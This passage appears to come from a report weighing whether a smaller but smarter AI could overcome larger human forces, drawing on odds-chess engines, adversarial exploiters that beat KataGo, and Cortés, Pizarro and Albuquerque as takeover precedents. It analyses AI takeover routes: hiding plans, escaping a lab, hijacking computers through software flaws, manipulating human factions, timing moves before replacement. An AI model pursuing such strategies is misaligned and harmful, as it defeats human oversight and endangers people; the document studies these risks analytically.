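Another likely reason for the disagreement is that weak programs and children make different mistakes. Even a shallow search usually detects when a piece can be taken for nothing, so a weak program can keep an extra knight that a child would soon give away. Hintze warns that no engine plays like a human and that his many adjustments may have added errors. In one odd result, playing without a bishop and a pawn was a bigger handicap than playing without a rook. Kaufman's figures are rough estimates, but they come from games between people. If he is right, a large advantage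 in resources protects competent defenders much better than incompetent ones.

### Playing a person, not a perfect opponent

Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. This works well in an ordinary game, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against best play. It then has little basis for choosing a move that sets a difficult problem over one that leads to a simple lost position. titotal noticed this weakness and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by setting traps that an amateur would find hard to see.

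The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, set out to build programs that could play well with fewer starting pieces. They first used a setting called "contempt", which makes the engine choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play still worsened quickly as more pieces were removed. It was especially bad without bishops, because the network seemed to "hallucinate" them back onto the board.

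*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, by the developer Marcogio9 (2024), describes how the team then trained the network further on games at knight odds against another engine that imitated strong human players. The new version played 18 unofficial games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14, drew two and lost two. The best earlier result at this handicap and speed was by the engine Komodo Dragon, which had won three of its 21 games against grandmasters and lost ten.

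The third improvement changed how the engine searches. Leela explores continuations one at a time, normally concentrating on the moves that have turned out best so far for each side, so a longer search focuses more on the opponent's strongest replies. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed how the program handles those replies. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes the proportions in which it has tried the different replies. It then picks replies at random in those proportions, however badly they turn out for the opponent. It still searches for its own best moves in the ordinary way.

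For example, suppose the program could set a trap. It wins 90% of the time if the opponent makes the natural reply, but only 10% if the opponent makes the correct one. A quiet alternative would win 20% of the time. In its first ten tries, the program examines the natural reply six times and the correct reply four times. An ordinary search soon shifts almost entirely to the correct reply because it is better for the opponent, so the program values the trap at about 10% and plays the quiet move. If the proportions are instead frozen at six to four, the trap is worth 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%, and the program sets it.

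Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program did worse searching 20,000 positions than searching 800, because the extra search prepared it for an opponent who never makes mistakes. Joshi reports that the new method added about 150 rating points in games against people online.

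Odds chess therefore requires more than skill at ordinary chess. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the program often has to make its position even worse, for instance by giving up more pawns, to create winning chances.

Some of the improvement doesn't depend on human weaknesses, though. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that the side with fewer pieces should avoid equal trades against any opponent, because trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. He thinks the odds programs also do better than ordinary engines when giving odds to other engines, although the advantage is probably smaller against engines that don't imitate people.

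### Results against strong players

Joshi writes that before 2023, even the best engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds chess. By 2025 the Leela bots were beating some of the best players in the world.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players of fast chess, played three matches against chess engines that started with fewer pieces. In the longest, the engine started without a knight, and the games were blitz, with three minutes for each player plus two seconds a move. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura won the first of 16 games, drew two and lost 13. He did better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without winning any. Nakamura later lost a blitz match by 9.5 to 4.5 against an engine that started without a rook, though he had the white pieces in eight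 of the 14 games. He drew his match against an engine that started without a queen, which was played in bullet games, which are even faster than blitz.

The most careful test with slow games took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which the bot, Leela, started without a rook and each human player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The organisers paid prizes for wins and draws and prevented players from getting computer help. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. It ran on a home computer and moved at blitz speed, playing up to 12 games at once.

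The bot scored 22 out of 31 (71%) against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which gives it a performance rating of 2321. With so few games, the true figure could easily be 100 points higher or lower. The estimate may also be too low, because most of the opponents were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Against titled players, the bot's performance rating was 2417.

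The Lc0 project also compared the human players' moves with Stockfish's choices, using Lichess's accuracy score. No player with an accuracy below 97% beat the bot, and some lost with 90 to 92%. The bot typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, then won after several smaller mistakes.

From these games, the Lc0 project estimates that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. The knight estimate is much less certain because the Jerusalem event included only two games at those odds, both of which the bot won.

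In March 2026, Kaufman, who helps to run the bots, offered a $300 prize for beating a bot that starts without its queen against an opponent who starts without a knight. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), a titled player had to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games within 16 hours to win. The bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players, when each side had three minutes and no added time, so Kaufman added one second per move.

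Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finally won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best player scored 25 to 32. At the slower speed, the bot's performance rating was about 2580 on the international blitz scale, even though it used a network trained for rook odds. Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds bots had helped him, so people can learn a bot's habits too.

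| Missing from the bot's side | Opponent | Speed | Score, bot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 19 strong players at the Jerusalem event | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |

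(Two or so of the Jerusalem players faced other handicaps, so slightly fewer than 19 played at rook odds.)

### What more time to think is worth

Chess programmers disagree about how much these blitz results prove. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that people make too many simple mistakes when they have only a few minutes, and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman answered that strong players are hard to recruit for long games, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He accepted that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower in slow chess.

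The rook-odds bot's results give a rough idea of how much thinking time matters. In blitz against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem its performance rating was 2321, nearly 600 points lower. For a 60-move game, each human player had about two hours in Jerusalem and about five minutes in blitz. So 24 times as much thinking time was worth almost 600 points to the humans, enough to multiply their odds of winning by about 30. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups of players were very different.

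Two matches at knight odds in January 2025 support the same conclusion. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat the Leela bot in slow games, winning two, losing one and drawing five. A day later, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings and a much stronger player than Benjamin, lost to it 8.5 to 0.5 in blitz.

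These figures suggest that titotal won easily because of the choice of engine. According to the Lc0 project, a person now needs to be close to international-master strength to break even at queen odds in blitz. If that means a rating of 2300, a player rated 1100 would score about one point in a thousand games. Even if slow games lowered the break-even rating by 600 points, roughly as they did at rook odds, the expected score would be about 3%, compared with the 90% that titotal achieved against Stockfish. The Elo formula is unreliable over such large differences, but the error would have to be enormous for such a player to score 90% against Lc0.

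titotal's general point still holds. A bot with only a king can't win, however clever it is, and Xiong showed that a very strong human can still beat one that has given up its queen for a knight. But the amount of material needed to stop a more skilful opponent was much larger than the experiment with Stockfish suggested.

### How much this says about AI

An odds bot starts with fewer pieces, but it is far more skilful than its opponent from the first move. Its wins are therefore good evidence that skill can make up for missing resources, but they are no evidence that an agent can start out less able and catch up. For a seed AI that begins below human level, the closer comparison would be titotal starting without a queen against Stockfish.

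The difference in resources is also modest. A side without its queen still has 30 of its 39 points of material, whereas the project in the earlier growth calculations started with a millionth of the world's ability. Chess has no equivalent to a handicap that large. titotal agrees that we can't learn from the experiment what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with a real AI.

Chess leaves out many of the ways a clever agent could reduce such a difference. Both players see the whole board, neither can persuade the other's pieces to change sides, and neither can invent a new weapon during the game. The human also knows from the start that they have an opponent, whereas an AI could keep its plans secret, as the one in Bostrom's scenario does.

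Other differences favour the larger side. A chess program can calculate everything it needs without running an experiment, so Amdahl's law doesn't limit it as it would limit an AI that has to build something. The program also doesn't depend on its opponent for electricity and, to use titotal's example, its opponent can't fire a missile at the computers it runs on.

In Jerusalem, the rook-odds bot lost about one game in six. If every loss had led to a permanent shutdown, as it might for an AI caught trying to escape, the bot would have had a 17% chance of surviving ten games.

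The bots' greatest strength is their model of how people play, which may also be difficult to reproduce outside chess. The developers were able to train the network on complete games against an engine that imitated human players. Lee's argument about strategy implies that politics offers no such practice, but an AI could practise breaking into copies of common software. The *exploiters* in the next section take this kind of practice much further by training against one specific opponent.

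Human players in the odds matches also can't use an engine, which would be their most obvious defence. A bot that starts a rook down should lose against perfect play. An amateur who had an extra rook and copied Stockfish's moves would very probably beat the Leela bot, even though Stockfish is worse than Leela at giving odds. This supports titotal's suggestion that people with more resources and a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a much more intelligent AI they can't. The suggestion depends on their AI staying on their side, as a chess engine always does.

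## Weak Go programs that beat superhuman ones

KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public, and at its usual settings it is far better than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games and then lost to a member of the research team who was a novice at Go. The program is an exploiter, which learns to beat one particular opponent instead of learning to play well. Unlike an odds bot, which is better at chess than the people it beats, this program was much worse at Go than KataGo.

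In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is usually safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

### Practising against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program started with random moves and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the new program had no access to the network's inner workings.

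A beginner that loses every game learns very little, so the exploiter first played an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers made it play a later version or let KataGo examine more positions before each move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The exploiter took one corner and left a few stones scattered around the rest of the board. KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, so KataGo passed. But under the rules in force, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring most of its territory, and it lost by about 86 points. The exploiter needed only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the exploiter lost its next 1,000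 games.

They repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and got a second exploiter with a completely different method. It needed 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it also beat the original, unrepaired version:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
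| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so it isn't a practical defence.

The researchers also put the exploiter on a public Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

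### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The exploiter starts by placing a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a chain of stones that forms a closed ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the exploiter surrounds this ring from the outside, then captures it and wins.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the exploiter began the trap on move 20, and KataGo could still have saved its ring until move 189. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

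The researchers confirmed that the ring shape was causing the mistake. When they broke the ring by changing a stone or two, without affecting the best move or the safety of any group, KataGo's assessment changed dramatically.

A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explained why the program's general strength didn't protect it. Fights between large groups are common when KataGo plays itself, so it learns to judge them well. Rings are rare in those games, and what KataGo learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them. More self-play improves KataGo's judgment of the positions it already reaches, but doesn't push either side towards the ones it misjudges.

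Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but not enough to protect it. When it examined 10 million positions per move, its losing mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six when it examined far fewer. The exploiter had apparently learned to set deeper traps. In five positions where KataGo had gone wrong, the researchers let it examine a billion positions, and it still chose a losing move every time.

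People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the Financial Times described as one level below the top amateur ranking, studied the exploiter's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest on the server. He then let the bot start with three, five and finally nine extra stones on the board, and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone start would almost never lose.

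Pelrine, who understood the trick and could adapt it, also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The exploiter won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo, because it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting about one in 1,250 of its practice games from positions with rings. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, a new KataGo network won 94.1% of its games against the original exploiter, even without looking ahead. But after Wang and colleagues gave the exploiter about 50% more training, it won 47% of games against that network when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

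In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair on later networks and tried two other repairs. They trained new exploiters against each repaired program.

Wu had continued the repair, and the KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had more than twice as much training on rings as the one from May 2023. New exploiters still beat both. One of them used a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones, apparently predicting that it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. The KataGo developer's best guess is that the network never learned to account for this rule, because the rule almost never changes which move is best.

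In the second repair, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. The final KataGo beat all the exploiters from earlier rounds, but the ninth exploiter could still beat it.

The third repair was a new Go program with a different kind of network. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it couldn't follow a ring all the way round. The new program used a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of top professionals if it examined enough positions, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

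| Repaired program | Positions examined per move | Won by a new exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (ring attack) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (two-stone gift) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues used less than 5% of the nine-round KataGo's training compute to train another exploiter against it. The exploiter won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

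Stopping each attack also took relatively little computing power. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. The defender still lost because it has to handle every variation, while the attacker needs only one that works. Rings can differ in size, in what they enclose and in how the groups around them are placed. A novice can handle most of these variations in much the same way, but KataGo seems to have to learn many of them separately.

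### Research since 2025

Tseng and colleagues suspected that the cause was practice against a single opponent with the same habits, and suggested training against a varied population instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of that idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained in populations were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a new exploiter eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

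Ordinary matches may also not show which of two programs is easier to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other had results 28 points apart when each played an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so the exact difference may be partly luck.

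Finding flaws is also getting easier. Wang and colleagues had to train an exploiter over a great many games, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that needs no training and searches directly for game situations that a program handles badly. This should help defenders as well as attackers, since either can run the search.

An exploiter can also play well against other opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that wins more from opponents with bad habits and still does nearly as well as possible against a perfect one. So far its developers have shown this only in very small versions of poker.

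In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He chose this handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (quoted by Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin lost the first game after KataGo's unusual second move made his month of preparation useless. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won the other two, the last by 11.5 points with calm play focused on territory. He said afterwards that he still wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

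Shin, the best player in the world, needed a head start to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while Pelrine, a far weaker player, gave a KataGo-based bot a nine-stone head start and won with one trick. The bots were several years apart, and Tseng and colleagues tested nothing newer than May 2024, so we can't tell from these results how well the trick would work on the KataGo that Shin played.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

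Suppose a strategy game has three plans. Attacking early beats building up an economy, because the builder has no army yet. Building up an economy beats heavy defence, because the builder ends up much richer. Heavy defence beats attacking early. No plan is the strongest, and the best choice depends on your opponent. Game theorists call this kind of strength *non-transitive*.

Elo ratings can't describe a cycle in which the early attacker usually beats the builder, the builder usually beats the defender, and the defender usually beats the early attacker. If each wins 75% of the time, the early attacker should be rated 191 points above the builder, and the builder 191 above the defender. The Elo formula then predicts that the early attacker will beat the defender 90% of the time, but it wins only 25%.

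The Go results form the same kind of circle. The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the exploiter. The exploiter's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it far below.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied the skill levels at which such circles are common. For each of several games, including Connect Four and a tiny version of Go, they created roughly 1,000 players, mostly by varying how far a simple program looked ahead, and compared the players' results. Circles were most common among players of middling strength and rare among the best and worst. The game looks like a spinning top if height stands for skill and width for the number of different styles that beat one another in circles.

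They also proved that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves. Each then looks up in a prearranged table who is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. Nobody would play like this, so the proof is only weak evidence about real games, but it shows how long circles among weak strategies can be.

Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo should have been fairly safe if circles are rare among the best players. One explanation is that a sample of 1,000 general-purpose players is very unlikely to include one that happens to fit a particular opponent's flaw, whereas Wang and colleagues found theirs by searching for it. KataGo also falls short of perfect play, since a perfect player would never fall for the ring.

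Some developers already train exploiters for defence. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, so that the main program would train against more of the playing styles that could beat it.

### What the exploiter needed, and who else could have it

The exploiter could practise against an exact copy of its opponent for over a million games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. The copy never changed, every game gave a clear result, and losing had no consequences. The exploiter was weak at Go, but the project behind it had plenty of computing power, using about 2,200 days of processor time on a powerful graphics chip.

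A modest AI attacking software could have similar conditions, because it can practise on its own copy without the owner knowing. People and institutions are harder to practise on, because nobody can copy them and a failed fraud may put the next victim on guard. But many of them are alike, so if a thousand companies use the same procedure to reset a forgotten password, a trick learned on one may work on the others, just as Pelrine's trick worked on several Go programs. AI systems have already found flaws in real organisations, as a later section describes.

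People could also use this approach against a superhuman AI. Its developer can freeze a copy, test it millions of times and delete it afterwards, so the developer is in about as good a position as the exploiter was. People would probably need automated help, since players had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their program did.

An escaped AI is a much harder target than KataGo. KataGo didn't learn from its losses, so Pelrine could use the same trick repeatedly. A seed AI that keeps redesigning itself might remove a flaw before anyone exploited it, though it might also add new ones. The exploiter that beat the newest KataGo was much less successful against an early version of KataGo, so knowledge of one version of an AI may not carry over to another.

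Beating KataGo also didn't make the exploiter any better at Go. The exploiter could win only one game at a time, whereas an AI with few resources could use a flaw in widely used software to take over thousands of computers.

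## Small forces against large ones in history

Between 1506 and 1533, three European commanders with very small forces conquered two empires and seized much of the trade of the Indian Ocean. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI with few resources and only a modest lead might do something similar. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explains that he was answering people who thought an AI would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

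Kokotajlo warned readers that he wasn't a historian, and he had read only Wikipedia articles when he wrote the post. He later read several histories of the conquests and decided that his main claims were right.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way there, Cortés found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. He entered the city as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. His expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés surprised and defeated it, then recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan soon rose against the Spanish, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Cortés came back in May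 1521 with a huge army of local allies, and the city fell in August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He met the emperor, Atahualpa, under a promise of peace, killed his attendants and captured him. Atahualpa's army stayed back, probably because it feared for his life. Pizarro gave orders through his hostage for months before killing him. He took the capital, Cuzco, in November 1533 with the help of some Inca generals. The Spanish didn't defeat the last Inca resistance until 1572.

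Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean and keep everyone else out of its trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513 and didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Afonso's success by writing that he had completed the plan by 1513. Still, by 1515 Portugal, a country of little more than a million people, held Goa, Malacca and Hormuz.

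| Commander | His own force | Opponent | Time taken | Main help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | About 500 at first, 1,000 by 1521 | Empire of several million | Just over 2 years | 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors |
| Pizarro | 168 at first | A larger empire | 1 year to take the capital, 40 to end resistance | Inca civil war and Inca allies |
| Afonso | Usually about 1,000 | Rich port cities and their fleets | About 9 years | Better ships, local allies, reinforcements from Portugal |

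### A modest lead

The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, but Kokotajlo doesn't think their technology was good enough to explain the conquest. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did.

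He thinks the missing factor was skill at strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. Neither Moctezuma nor Atahualpa had dealt with such people before.

Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, a modest advantage in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place, and serious quarrels among its own leaders. A small AI might therefore be able to take over with better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, without tiny self-copying machines or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. It could also advise one group of people while they defeated another, and end up in charge of the winners. He adds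 that AIs might take over while competing fiercely with one another, since Cortés had to fight other Spaniards and Pizarro's men fought a civil war.

Some military historians think the Spanish had much more than a modest technological lead in the Americas. Horses, steel weapons and disciplined infantry formations were old inventions in Europe and Asia, and a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. On this view, Cortés and Pizarro had weapons thousands of years ahead of their opponents'.

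Afonso is a better example of a modest lead, because his enemies also had guns, steel and horses. But his advantage was greatest at sea, where local ships couldn't stand up to his because they were built differently. He chose targets he could attack and supply from the sea, and didn't try to conquer the Indian interior. His success is good evidence that a small force can gain a lot of power by being superior in one important area, but not that it can take over everything else.

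### An army of allies

Cortés had 500 men against an empire of millions when he landed, but he won with a far larger army. At the final attack on Tenochtitlan, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about the same size. Only about one in a hundred of Cortés's soldiers was Spanish.

Kokotajlo accepts this and makes it central to his argument. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you, in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. A small force can begin this process because it doesn't have to defeat all its rivals at once. This is a better account than the image of a few Spaniards beating an empire, and it also explains how a small AI could avoid the open battle it would lose under Lanchester's laws.

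A commenter on the talk suggested that conquest may spread like an epidemic. Once a conqueror's advantage is large enough for each victory to help with the next, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer. Similarly, the richest people in the world own businesses that can grow until they serve the whole world, and they aren't a million times as clever as everyone else.

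Even so, no conqueror has ever taken the whole world. Another commenter estimated that the largest empires before modern times had about 60 million people each, and that those that grew much larger soon split. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and broke apart within a generation. Kokotajlo replied that as an empire grows, messages take longer to arrive and loyalty becomes harder to maintain. An AI could send messages much faster, and copies of one AI might remain loyal to each other, so this limit may not apply. But the AI would then be doing something no human conqueror has done, so we can't use the historical cases to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

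Cortés's allies had their own plans. Those who hated the Aztecs, such as the Tlaxcalans, had reason to think they were using him rather than the other way round, and the Spanish did treat the Tlaxcalans better than other peoples after the war. The Spanish left many local rulers in place for years and collected tribute through existing systems. Cortés also relied on local knowledge. To negotiate, he needed both Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and a Mayan language, and a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned that Mayan language.

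Support from home mattered too, though not equally in each case. Portugal sent Afonso ships and reinforcements. Cortés had to defy his superiors, but he still gained men and supplies from ships that arrived later, and both he and Pizarro could claim to represent a powerful king. As Kokotajlo points out, Spain and Portugal never committed more than a small part of their strength, but those contributions were large compared with the original forces. An AI that escaped from a laboratory would have no such support unless a company or government chose to provide it.

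### Smallpox and civil war

Several readers of the post objected that the conquests had succeeded mostly because of disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases from across the Atlantic, which by some estimates eventually killed 90% or more of them.

Kokotajlo gave two main answers. First, Afonso had no help from a new disease. Second, if a small force defeats an opponent 10,000 times its size after disease has destroyed 90% of that opponent's strength, it has still defeated the equivalent of one 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising.

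The critics replied that when a society loses most of its people, its strength may fall by a much larger share. Suppose an army of 100,000 loses half its soldiers and nearly all its commanders. It still has 50,000 people, but if they can't agree on whom to obey, they may be no stronger than a few thousand who do agree.

Smallpox helps to explain the Spanish victory in Mexico in 1521, but it can't explain how Cortés got so far in his first year. It probably arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest him, after he had won allies, entered Tenochtitlan and captured Moctezuma. The epidemic killed Moctezuma's successor and many other people before the final siege, but it killed many of Cortés's allies too. It also helps to explain why the Spanish, rather than their far more numerous allies, ruled Mexico afterwards.

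In Peru, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, arrived several years before Pizarro. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and the heir he had chosen, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war. Atahualpa had just won it when Pizarro arrived. Pizarro could not have planned any of this, and he found allies on the losing side.

Kokotajlo once added a warning to his post that his conclusion might hold only during "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading more history. The warning was reasonable, at least for Peru. He had argued that civil wars are common, so an AI could wait for one or help start it, but waiting is dangerous if the AI's owners might replace it first.

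### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considers the objection that he picked his cases to suit his argument, since anyone who looks for small forces that won will find some. He answers that luck is unlikely to have produced three such successes from one small region within a few decades. He had predicted a third case before he looked for one and found Afonso. He also says there weren't many failures, because the Aztecs and the Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean.

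When someone asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve groups had wandered around the Americas and died without finding much. Several better-known expeditions did find opponents and lost to them:

- In 1517, Maya warriors killed about half of Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's men, and he died of his wounds.
- Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528. Only four survived.
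- Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich with Pizarro, took about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He died there, and about half of his men got out without having conquered anything.
- In Chile, the Mapuche killed Pedro de Valdivia in 1553, and many of them remained independent for another three centuries.

The Maya resisted the Spanish for much longer than the Aztecs did, though the two peoples were close neighbours, had similar weapons and suffered from the same diseases. Francisco de Montejo failed twice to conquer Yucatán before his son succeeded in the 1540s, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Like the Mapuche, the Maya had no single emperor, so the Spanish couldn't win control of the whole people by kidnapping one man.

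Kidnapping the ruler worked in Mexico and again in Peru, much as Pelrine's ring trick worked on one Go program after another. Both empires had the same flaw, which was that everybody obeyed one person who could be captured. Opponents who have heard of a trick can prepare for it. Japan's rulers knew from Dutch traders that an American fleet was coming before it arrived in 1853, and the man in charge stayed well away from the negotiations. Western powers forced Japan to open its ports but never conquered it.

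Three successes can prove that something is possible, but they are much worse evidence of how often it happens. Even if Mexico and Peru were the only attempts that counted, a commander with a 22% chance in each would win both about one time in twenty. The two cases also aren't independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés.

All three commanders had fewer resources than their opponents, but they already had better weapons or ships, so like the odds bots in chess, they did not start out weak.

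### Wars the weaker side won

A fairer test would include all wars of a certain kind, whoever won. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tried this for 1800 to 1998, mostly using the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's result, because that side usually had commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it still had at least five times the weaker side's power.

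Because this measure multiplies two numbers, the threshold is lower than it sounds. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent has about ten times the power, or five times after halving. In Vietnam, the United States had roughly ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its soldiers, a ratio of about 50 to 1 after halving. These differences are large, but far smaller than the one between Pizarro's 168 men and the Inca empire.

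The weaker side won nearly 30% of the wars, and its chances improved over time. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft (2017) reports the stronger side's results by period from Arreguín-Toft (2005), the book that followed the article. The table's first column of percentages comes from Toft (2017) and the second from the article.

| Period | Stronger side failed to win | Sides used opposite approaches |
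|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 12% | 6% |
| 1850–99 | 20% | 10% |
| 1900–49 | 35% | 16% |
| 1950–98 | More than half | 22% |

Arreguín-Toft explains weaker sides' victories by whether the two sides used the same kind of approach. A direct approach means trying to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by beating its army, while an indirect approach means trying to destroy its will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, including attacks on civilians. When both sides used the same kind of approach, the stronger won 76% of the time. When one was direct and the other indirect, the weaker won 63% of the time. Wars with different approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7.

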